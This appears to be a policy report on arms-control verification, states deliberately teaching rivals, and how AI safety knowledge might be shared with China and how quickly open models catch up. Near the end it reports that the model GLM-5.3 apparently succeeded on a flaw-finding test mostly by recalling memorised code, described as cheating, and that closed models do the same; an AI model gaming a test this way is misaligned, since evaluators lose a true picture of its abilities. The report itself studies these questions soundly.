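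In late 1983 the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, for ways to monitor the exits of a missile factory. Sandia began developing specific designs in 1986 and built a full-scale demonstration site. The eventual system used X-rays to check the dimensions of a missile's second stage, which differed between the SS-20 and the SS-25. Inspectors could confirm that a missile was not an SS-20 without seeing most of the SS-25.

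Fujimoto and Benz instead describe a neutron detector. The two accounts are compatible because the instruments served different purposes. Missiles left the factory without their nuclear warheads, the source of the neutrons, so inspectors at the gate needed X-rays. At missile bases, a neutron detector could distinguish the three warheads of an SS-20 from the single warhead of an SS-25 without revealing the warheads' design.

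The Americans built the X-ray system, so they had to explain to Soviet experts how it worked. After the treaty was in force, Soviet officials complained that the device, called CargoScan, recorded images several centimetres larger than the rules allowed. The complaint showed that the host could inspect the instrument's output and object to it. Daley uses the term "filterability" for the general requirement that the state under inspection should be able to verify what the monitor collected, kept and passed on.

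The treaty set up one permanent monitoring post in each country. It let inspectors check the initial declarations, watch the destruction of missiles and confirm that former missile sites had closed. Article XI also gave each side a quota of short-notice inspections.

| Years after the treaty took effect | Short-notice inspections each side could make per year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 20 | 60 |
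| 4 to 8 | 15 | 75 |
| 9 to 13 | 10 | 50 |

The quota came to 185 inspections over thirteen years. In the first three years, each side could make almost three times the seven inspections a year that Moscow had rejected as too many in the test ban negotiations. But these inspections covered only sites that the two governments had declared. Inspectors could not follow a suspicious signal anywhere in the country, as they would have needed to do to investigate a tremor.

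Both governments knew that such limited inspections could miss some violations. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, wrote that the more certain a state wants to be about its rival, the more intrusive the inspections it must accept at home. In November 1987, less than a month before the treaty was finished, senior officials had agreed on which missiles to ban but were still arguing about verification. The United States wanted to keep Soviet inspectors out of some of its own sites.

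By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The inspections ended in 2001, as planned, but the ban had no end date. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and complained that the Americans had not given enough detail to identify the missile. The United States did not publicly identify it until 2017, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. A monitoring post at Votkinsk might not have settled the dispute, because inspectors there had looked for a different kind of missile. But without routine inspections, the United States had to decide how much of its own intelligence to reveal.

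### After New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, combined outside observation with narrow inspections. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. They gave each other detailed data on their forces twice a year, assigned a unique identifier to every missile and bomber, and notified each other when one moved or changed status. Each could inspect the other up to eighteen times a year.

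The treaty also let inspectors count warheads without seeing them. The inspectors chose a missile at a base, and the host covered the objects on its front section before showing it to them. They then checked whether the number of covered objects matched the declared number of warheads. If the host said that an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it for neutrons. The CIA had recommended a similar approach in 1951, in which inspectors would count weapons without examining their design.

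According to the State Department, the two countries carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the treaty. They stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and did not resume them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, and the United States later withheld its own data in response. Both said they would continue to respect the numerical limits.

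As Fujimoto and Benz record, the treaty expired in February 2026. From 5 February, the two governments were no longer legally bound to limit their weapons, exchange data or admit inspectors, though inspections had stopped almost six years earlier. Satellites can still show each government the other's silos, bombers at their bases and submarines in port, but not how many warheads each missile carries. For that, the two governments must now rely on old inspection data and whatever their intelligence agencies can learn.

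Old data remains useful for a while because nuclear forces change slowly. A state needs time to load extra warheads onto a large number of missiles, and it cannot quickly build a new type of missile in secret. With the end of New START, each side therefore becomes less certain about the other's forces each year, but the information from 328 inspections does not lose all its value at once.

### What AI negotiators could use

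AI chips are the closest thing in AI to the missiles that New START inspectors counted. They are physical objects, and states could give each one an identifier and declare its location. Inspectors could then count the chips in a data centre without asking what they had computed. Unlike missile silos, chips are small enough to move or hide, so satellites could not confirm the count.

Hickey (2024), who worked at OpenAI, reaches a similar conclusion in *The GPT Dilemma*, which asks at which stage an observer could best tell civilian from military AI. The paper finds that data, algorithms and compute can all serve either purpose, but that compute offers the most promising basis for telling them apart. The task gets harder after training because one model can do many jobs. For example, a model that helps doctors with diagnoses might also sort casualties on a battlefield. The paper suggests that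 states could also limit particular weapon platforms, an approach similar to limiting launchers because their missiles were hard to count.

SALT shows a danger in limiting whatever is easiest to count. The superpowers limited launchers and then put more warheads on each missile. A limit on chips or training compute would likewise give developers a stronger reason to improve their algorithms.

The X-ray system at Votkinsk is harder to imitate in AI. It worked because the banned and permitted missiles differed in a physical dimension that the Soviet Union could not change without redesigning the missile. A forbidden training run, by contrast, may use the same chips, power and cables as a permitted one. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent of the physical measurements that nuclear verification relies on. Researchers are studying the internal workings of models, but their methods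 cannot yet produce evidence about a model's dangers that experts would generally accept.

An agreement that limits only the size of training runs would avoid this difficulty, but governments would have to keep revising the threshold. The definition of an SS-20 missile did not need to change between 1988 and 2001, whereas a training run of a size that is harmless with today's methods might produce a dangerous model with next year's.

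The telemetry rules may be more useful to AI negotiators than the X-ray system. Suppose the United States learns from an informant in a Chinese laboratory that the laboratory has carried out an undeclared training run. To accuse China convincingly, Washington might have to reveal details that only a few people knew, and so expose the informant. If China had to hand over standard records for every large cluster, Washington could complain about a gap in the records instead. As with START I, this would work only if the records were complete, and they might reveal a good deal about how a laboratory trains its models.

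Inspectors would also have to find violations earlier than they did with missiles. A missile can be stopped at the factory gate before it reaches an army, but a model can be copied as soon as training ends. Daley points out that detecting a forbidden run after the model has been copied provides information but no warning. He wants records that inspectors can check during training and a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

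AI negotiators would also have less time to develop their instruments. Sandia had about four years between the Pentagon's request and the signing of the INF Treaty. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that governments later included in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI negotiators cannot wait that long, and proposes short rounds of testing that companies, scientists and governments could begin before formal negotiations. Each government could also use these tests to find out what its own proposals would expose, which Washington learned late in the INF negotiations.

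## Cases in which a state taught its rival on purpose

States that admit inspectors reveal knowledge in order to get an agreement. Some states have also taught a rival something because they expected to benefit from its understanding. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks for nuclear weapons, lectured its premier on why missile defence was futile, and later offered to share a missile defence that it had not yet built. Before the Cold War, it had published an account of how it made the atomic bomb.

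### Publishing the story of the bomb

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released a history of the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that had built the bomb. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the early stages of the project, wrote the history. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, warned in the foreword to the *Smyth Report* (Smyth, 1945) that military security ruled out telling the full story.

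Smyth explained in his preface that citizens were ultimately responsible for national policy and could decide wisely only if informed. Few could follow nuclear physics, so he wrote for engineers and scientists who could explain it to the rest. The government sold the report openly. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog about nuclear policy, mentions a copy that cost thirty-five cents and calls the report essential reading for anyone keenly interested in the bomb, including foreigners.

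Publication also helped protect secrets. Thousands of scientists were about to return to civilian life, and they needed to know what they could talk about. Groves wrote that the report contained all the scientific information the government could release without harming national security, and he threatened severe penalties for disclosing more. The physicist Frank von Hippel defends the report on these grounds in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, a reply to an article whose title credited Smyth with a "misinformation coup".

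The report covered fission physics, the reactors that made plutonium and the methods of separating the useful form of uranium. It left out implosion, which the Nagasaki bomb used to compress plutonium with explosives, and most of the chemistry and metallurgy. A reader could easily conclude that physicists had done nearly all the work. Such a selective account can mislead, although von Hippel is right that it was not misinformation.

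The Soviet government had the Smyth Report translated and printed in large numbers. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn recalls in *The Gulag Archipelago* that he read a copy as a prisoner and later described it to his cellmates. Soviet scientists could learn from the report which methods had worked for the Americans and avoid some dead ends. It was also easier to use than stolen documents, because Soviet leaders could give a published book to any engineer but showed the stolen documents to very few people.

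Historians generally think that spies helped the Soviet programme more than the Smyth Report did. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory, gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, two months before the report appeared. The first Soviet bomb copied that design, including the implosion method that the report left out. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one.

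Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates the American monopoly from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the Soviet test on 29 August 1949, just over four years. Those dates do not show how much time the report saved the Soviets, because their scientists also used stolen designs and their own research.

The Smyth Report is only a partial example of teaching a rival, because the US government did not want to inform the Soviet bomb programme. It expected the report to benefit public debate and make secrecy rules clearer at home, and accepted that the Soviets would read it too.

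### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States wanted the Soviet Union to learn about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because many of those weapons were at bases used by allied forces. A Soviet officer acting without orders could start a nuclear war as easily as an American one, so American officials had reason to hope that Moscow would install locks too.

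The United States had to decide how much to tell the Soviet Union about the locks on its nuclear weapons. The basic idea, that a weapon should not work until someone enters a code, would not help the Soviet Union build a more powerful warhead. A wiring diagram would be more dangerous to share because the lock is connected to the circuits that arm the weapon. The diagram might reveal something about the warhead's design or help a thief get past the lock on a stolen American weapon.

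The United States therefore disclosed the idea of coded locks for nuclear warheads but kept the designs secret. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a speech at an arms-control symposium in Michigan. The Soviet Union later used coded locks of its own, but it also had special units guarding its warheads. It is hard to tell how much American hints influenced the Soviet locks.

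The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied this episode and later American dealings with Russia, China and Pakistan in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He asked when a state can share nuclear safety and security technology with a rival, given that the same knowledge may reveal something about weapons.

| Recipient | Period | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1960s | Explained the idea of coded locks but kept the designs secret |
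| Russia | 1990s | Had its weapons laboratories work with Russian ones to protect warheads and nuclear material |
| China | 1990s | Allowed some contact between laboratories but did not share the locks |
| Pakistan | After 2001 | Paid for training and guards' equipment but did not share the locks |

Ding argues that the method of teaching depends on how complex the technology is. A state can convey a simple idea in a speech or a conversation and reveal almost nothing else. A complex system requires practical knowledge that specialists pick up by working together, so the recipient's engineers have to ask detailed questions, and the teaching state's engineers have to judge which ones they can safely answer. This requires trust, which the two groups build over years.

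Pakistan's case shows how distrust on both sides can prevent states from sharing nuclear security technology. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2007 that Washington had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons. American officials worried that sharing warhead locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. Pakistani officials feared that the locks might contain a hidden means of disabling Pakistan's weapons.

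Ding's four cases do not fully separate the effects of trust between scientists from those of good relations between governments. Russia in the 1990s was short of money and barely a rival, which made cooperation easier. Contacts between American and Chinese laboratories ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. Even scientists who trusted each other needed their governments' permission to continue.

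Contacts between experts can survive a breakdown between governments. According to the NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, strategic competition has derailed official US-Chinese engagement on the subject. But American and Chinese specialists met in July 2026 at a nuclear security centre near Beijing that the two countries had opened together ten years earlier. Their unofficial dialogue has included several meetings since 2018. It could not authorise a transfer of technology, but it might save the two governments time if they ever wanted to arrange one.

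### Teaching an argument instead of a technology

In 1967, the Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow, and President Johnson was under pressure to build an American one. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, believed such systems would only speed up the arms race. If a state facing 1,000 warheads builds defences that can stop 400, its rival can add 400 more, and 1,000 will still get through. If stopping a warhead costs three times as much as adding one, the defender will have spent three times as much as its rival and be no safer.

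Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met that June in Glassboro, New Jersey. Benjamin Read records in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* that at lunch on 23 June, Johnson had McNamara put the case for limiting both offensive and defensive weapons. McNamara shared his reasoning but withheld the technical details of American weapons, and nothing in his argument would have helped Soviet engineers build a better missile or interceptor. If the argument persuaded Kosygin, both countries would save money and face fewer warheads.

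McNamara's talk did not persuade Kosygin, who replied that offensive weapons caused much more tension than defences and that he would agree only if the talks covered the whole arms race. McNamara repeated that he wanted to limit both kinds, but that afternoon Kosygin was still complaining about an earlier speech in which McNamara had said that offensive weapons were cheaper than defences, which Kosygin considered a commercial approach. Two days later, Johnson asked several times when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives, and Kosygin said that they should first discuss Vietnam and the Middle East. The National Security Archive (2021), a research institute in Washington, describes Kosygin as "bemused" by McNamara's talk.

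The setting may have been partly to blame. In August 1967, an American diplomat wrote from Moscow to the secretary of state about a conversation with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington (letter in the National Security Archive). Dobrynin thought it had been a mistake to have McNamara speak in front of so many people instead of privately to Kosygin. The diplomat added that the lunch had ended before McNamara could finish.

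The same letter suggests two deeper problems. The diplomat had assured Dobrynin that Washington was not trying to freeze an advantage, but Moscow had reason to suspect that it was, since the United States still had more long-range missiles. Dobrynin also said that diplomats struggled to win this debate in Moscow because opponents of an agreement could raise technical arguments that the diplomats could not answer. The letter's writer took these opponents to be the Soviet military, whom Kosygin would have had to persuade even if McNamara had convinced him.

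Five years later, the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited missile defences. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), partly credits years of discussion between Soviet and American scientists, who could answer the generals' technical objections. But by then the United States was also building its own defence, and a Soviet leader could have wanted to stop that programme even if he rejected McNamara's theory. The treaty is therefore weak evidence that the Soviets were persuaded by what McNamara taught them.

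A rival can check an argument of this kind for itself, which it can't do with a promise about future behaviour. But it may suspect the motives of whoever makes the argument. If the country leading in AI explained why its rival should slow down, the rival might agree with every step of the reasoning and still suspect that the leader wanted to preserve its lead.

### An offer that Gorbachev did not believe

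In 1983 President Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for defences, some of them in space, against ballistic missiles. Soviet leaders worried that the United States could attack first and then use the system to stop the remaining Soviet missiles. According to the Nuclear Museum, Reagan offered to share the system when he met Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in 1985, but Gorbachev did not find the offer credible.

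Reagan tried again at the Reykjavik summit on 11 October 1986. According to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he proposed a treaty that would commit the United States in advance to sharing the benefits of strategic defence, while both countries eliminated their ballistic missiles. He hoped to show that he was not seeking the ability to strike first. The treaty would also have allowed American work on SDI to continue.

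The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that later in the same meeting, Gorbachev told Reagan he could not take the offer seriously. He said the United States would not sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories, so sharing its most advanced technology would require a "second American Revolution". Reagan replied that he would give up the project if he thought others would not benefit from it. Gorbachev said he doubted that Reagan knew what the project contained.

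Gorbachev was right to be sceptical about the technology. In early 1987, Reagan told his senior advisers that he had made the offer to reassure the Soviet Union. But according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, George Shultz, his secretary of state, reminded the group that they were offering to "share the benefits of SDI, not the technology". He explained that eliminating ballistic missiles would let the whole world share those benefits. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, said the idea of sharing had always "scared the pants off some".

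The minutes do not record what frightened them, but the military dangers were obvious. Soviet engineers with a working American interceptor could have copied its sensors and computers or learned how to fool it. If both countries had the same defence, each could also have tested its missiles against its own copy. To keep the shield effective, the United States would have had to withhold the details the Soviet Union most needed to judge whether it was getting the same protection.

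Reagan suggested to his advisers that the United States could deploy an international defence against any ballistic missile, with an international group monitoring the work. Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser, warned that Moscow would try to fill the group with people it could influence. When Weinberger asked whether the United States would wait for Soviet agreement, Reagan replied "Hell no!", which was more or less what Gorbachev suspected.

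The offer also had a timing problem, because the United States had no working defence to share in 1986. By the time it had one, it would need Soviet cooperation less, and another president might be in office. Fearon described this kind of commitment problem. Moscow received no technology and kept its own plan, which Gorbachev called an "asymmetrical" response.

McNaughton's audience could use the idea of a lock as soon as they heard it, without trusting the United States any further. A government that promised to share its AI safety research after winning the AI race would struggle to be believed, as Reagan did. It would be more believable if it shared some of that research now.

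### A test for sharing AI safety knowledge

A government deciding whether to teach a rival about AI safety can ask whether the lesson would make the rival's system safer without making it better able to harm the teacher on purpose. For the lesson to be worthwhile, the added safety has to benefit the teacher too, for instance by preventing an accident that could spread across borders. The teacher also has to check whether the lesson would expose its own systems, as sharing the wiring of a nuclear lock would have done.

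Whether it is safe to teach a rival often depends on the level of detail. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the example of nuclear locks to warn that the United States should not advance China's AI capabilities while helping to make them safer. It suggests that discussing procedures for managing risk or reporting incidents may be safer than technical cooperation. But it also argues that cooperation may depend on a record of contact between experts. If the two sides discussed only procedures, they might lack the trust to work together on a complex technical problem later.

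Secure storage of model weights comes closest to passing the test. A laboratory can encrypt the weights, limit who can access them and restrict how quickly data can leave the building. None of this makes the model better at any task. If a Chinese laboratory protected a dangerous model in this way, a criminal group would find it harder to steal, and Americans would be safer too. The United States could teach the general methods but withhold how any American laboratory uses them, because those details would help Chinese hackers.

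The main drawback would be that the measures that keep criminals out of a laboratory also keep out American spies, who may be an important source of information about what China is building. The United States would have to decide whether it was more worried about a third party stealing the model or about losing sight of China's progress. Better security in Chinese laboratories would also make an agreement harder to verify if the agreement relied mainly on unilateral monitoring.

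Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to judge. Suppose a test gives a model 200 practice computer networks to see whether it can break into them. A developer can use the results to decide whether the model is safe to release, but can also make the model a better hacker by training it on the same networks and rewarding each success. In biology, a detailed set of questions might show which steps in making a pathogen are the most difficult.

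The teaching state could instead explain its testing procedure and keep the dangerous tasks secret. It might describe how many attempts to give the model, how to check whether the model is hiding an ability, and which results should delay a release. The rival would then write its own tasks. This matters for the 2026 plan for the United States and China to exchange model-testing practices. Even describing the procedure could expose the teaching state somewhat, because a rival that knows how American laboratories test their models may be able to guess what they miss.

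Training methods that make a model more reliable usually fail the test. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI studied one in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They had people rank a model's answers, then used the rankings to train it to do what users wanted. People preferred the trained model's answers to those of a model more than a hundred times larger that had not been trained this way. The method reduced some unwanted behaviour, but it also made a small model far more useful, for military as well as civilian purposes.

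Some reliability methods lower the risk of an accidental attack but do little to help a weapon hit its targets. For example, a developer could train a model that controls a drone to hold fire when it loses contact with its operator. A method that halves the rate at which the drone misidentifies vehicles would also prevent some accidents, but it would make deliberate attacks more effective. A government could reasonably share the first method and withhold the second.

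### Would a safer weapon be used more?

A lesson that passes this test could still do harm if the rival responds by using its system more widely. A government that worries about unauthorised use may keep its nuclear weapons in a few guarded stores. Once it has reliable locks, it may send the weapons out to many more units. Pakistan has long been thought to store some of its warheads apart from their missiles, and locks might make it more willing to keep them assembled.

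Suppose a state keeps 100 weapons ready for use, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of unauthorised use in a year. The total risk is about 1 in 100 a year. If locks cut the chance for each weapon to 1 in 100,000, the state would need more than 1,000 ready weapons before the total risk exceeded that level. By this measure, locks are worth sharing unless they lead to a more than tenfold increase in ready weapons.

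The calculation leaves out deliberate use, which may matter more. A state with more weapons ready can launch a larger attack at short notice. But dispersed weapons are harder for an enemy to destroy, so their owner has less reason to fire them early in a crisis. Locks could therefore make deliberate use either more or less likely.

For AI, the objection is strongest against lessons that improve reliability. An army that knows its targeting software makes a mistake in one picture out of ten will probably make an officer check every target. If the error rate falls to one in a thousand, the army may let the software fire without a check. Each decision would be more accurate, but the army could attack faster and on a larger scale, and its enemy would have less time to correct a misunderstanding.

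The strength of the objection depends on whether unreliability is keeping the rival from deploying its system. If the rival is already deploying an unreliable system because it fears falling behind, a safety lesson will reduce the danger without changing that decision. If only unreliability is stopping it, the lesson may remove a useful restraint. The teaching state can get some idea of which is true by watching how quickly the rival puts new systems into service after a failure.

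The objection is weaker against secure weight storage, because few governments are likely to keep a model out of use only because they fear theft. Tests for dangerous capabilities could make a rival either more or less cautious. A government that learns its model can help make a pathogen has a reason to hold the model back, but one whose model passes the test may release it sooner, even if the testers missed the danger. The teaching state should therefore explain how a test can miss a dangerous ability before it discusses what score counts as a pass.

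## Measurements of how fast rivals copy or counter AI capabilities

Keeping an AI capability secret helps a state only until its rival builds something as good or finds a way to defeat it. Armed forces do not publish how long that takes, so the best measurements come from commercial AI. Most compare closed models, which a company runs on its own computers, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Chinese companies now make most of the leading open-weight models and American companies make the leading closed ones, so the gap between the two types of model is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

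### How long the followers take

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day up to 28 May, its researchers took that day's best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The time since that date was the day's lag.

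The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Because test scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the results, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older, scored 153.5. Kimi had not caught up under the stricter rule, but the difference may be small enough to count as a tie under the looser one.

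Epoch thinks even these figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

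In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, but only in hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten runs on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. They estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the full attack.

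AISI concluded that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind the leading models, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. That range understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on the simulated network, where it did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that had not been among the leaders. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence, because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also lack active defenders, so success on them does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company. However, a run that cost about $85 with Anthropic's model cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make up for a weaker model by trying more often.

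Newer figures cover GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) released in August 2026. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports an American government estimate that the model was about four months behind on cyber tasks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag using a version of Epoch's index limited to cyber tests.

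| Measured by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months (between 4 and 14) |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, short cyber tasks | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
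| US government, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates in the last two rows are for the same model but differ by two or three months, which is at least half of a four-month lead. Other tests of GLM-5.3 disagree even more. On a test of attacks against part of Google's Chrome browser, it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anthropic had announced Mythos about four months before GLM-5.3 appeared. But the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 longer attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment.

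Some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill may come from memory. In another of Irregular's tests, it had to find flaws that the testers had planted in publicly available code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so the lag figure is not necessarily wrong, but a model that relies on recognising code may do much worse on a rival's private software.

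A lag in months also does not show how far ahead the leader is now. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on another index, matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. The best closed model at the time scored 60. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. A government worried about an imminent attack would care more about the current gap in capability than about the matching model's age.

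### What a lag leaves unexplained

A follower can stay a fixed time behind the leader without copying anything. Suppose that two companies independently find the same methods and each multiplies its computing power by ten every year, but one starts with a tenth as much as the other. That company will always be a year behind. A tenfold gap is plausible, since Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and MiniMax combined.

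A follower can close the gap in at least six ways, and secrecy hinders some of them much more than others.

| Channel | What the follower gains | What the leader could do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that something works | A reason to spend money on it | Hide the result |
| Published methods | Instructions | Stop publishing |
| Distillation | Answers on which to train its own model | Restrict who can use the model |
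| Stolen weights | The model itself | Improve security |
| Hired staff | Practical knowledge, including what failed | Pay people more to stay |
| Independent discovery | A method of its own | Very little, except limit its access to chips |

Knowing that a capability is possible can greatly help rivals reproduce it. Epoch AI compares this effect to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after one had shown it was possible. Its evidence includes AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing the system within seven months of its release, despite limited public information about it. But the team did have some information about the system, so the seven months do not isolate the effect of knowing it was possible.

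Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and Epoch AI notes that they move both from the richest laboratories to poorer ones and the other way round. It also notes that junior researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Hiring may therefore help the leader at least as much as its followers.

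These measurements might not detect stolen weights at all. A government that had stolen a leading model could run it in secret for its intelligence service while its country's companies kept releasing models four months behind. The published lag would then not measure what the government could do.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first widely available reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released an open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, four months later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that it did not fully catch up. By contrast, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

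OpenAI had not published its full method for training o1, but it had said that the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and gets a reward for good ones. It had also said that o1's scores improved with more of this training and more time to think. Competitors therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly where to use their compute. Partly to protect its competitive advantage, OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, which made it harder to train another model on that reasoning.

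DeepSeek was also well prepared to discover the method for itself. In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, it had published the training algorithm it would later use for R1. It may already have been working on a reasoning model, and o1 may only have persuaded it to hurry. A company without that experience would probably have needed longer than four months to respond to the same announcement.

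The case shows that a capable follower can come close within four months when the leader shows results but withholds the method. How much the announcement contributed to that speed is unclear, because nobody knows when DeepSeek would have finished without it. R1 was also less useful than its test scores suggested. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the jobs customers pay Anthropic to do.

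### The dispute over distillation

American developers say that Chinese companies catch up partly by distilling American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. American AI companies want Washington to regulate the practice, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026). In April the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar accusation against foreign companies, mainly Chinese ones. China's embassy in Washington called the allegations baseless.

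DeepSeek had already given its own account of R1 in a 2025 *Nature* article. It denied deliberately training on OpenAI's answers, but said its training data included web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which its own model might have learned indirectly. Outsiders cannot easily check either side's claims. Anthropic can see who uses its models but not what they do with the answers, and it has a commercial interest in restrictions on its competitors. The Chinese companies know what they trained on but have a reason not to admit it.

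There is better evidence on how much distillation could help. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition, against 79.8 per cent for R1, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 per cent. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy, but concludes that distillation could plausibly cut the compute a follower needs severalfold, though probably not by the factor of ten that would make up for the follower's smaller budget. A distilled model may also do well on familiar tests and poorly elsewhere, and the follower still has to do much of the reinforcement learning itself.

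The amount of access matters too. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion from Claude. If foreign testers asked a model 1,000 questions and got 5,000 tokens in reply to each, they would collect 5 million tokens, about 1/800 of the estimate for R1. They would learn something about how capable the model is but would have far too little text to distil it.

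Distillation may help explain why some followers remain behind. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests in its headline that distillation may be the reason. That is possible if Kimi K3 learned to imitate its teacher model's answers without training on the hardest tasks, but Moonshot's smaller supply of compute could have caused the same gap.

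### Finding a counter

A rival may be able to counter a weapon long before it could build its own. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its targets about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, he said, after Russia had adapted its jamming, the rate was 6 per cent. He estimated that a new weapon in the war in Ukraine worked at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appeared.

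The *Washington Post* reported in May 2024 that confidential Ukrainian assessments also showed the shell's success rate falling below 10 per cent, but over several months. The two accounts give similar sizes for the decline but different speeds, and the six-week figure may come from a section of the front where Russian jamming was strong. In similar cycles, drone crews changed radio frequencies to escape jamming, and the jammers followed. Both armies later began to steer some drones through a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect.

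To counter Excalibur, Russian engineers had to interfere with the signal it relied on, not learn how to build it, and they could see every day whether they were succeeding. A rival in peacetime gets no such feedback, so it would probably take longer to find a counter to an AI weapon. Disclosure could shorten that time. If a rival needs six weeks to adapt to a weapon it first sees in battle, the owner has six weeks to use the weapon effectively. An inspection that reveals the weapon's weakness two months before the war could eliminate that period.

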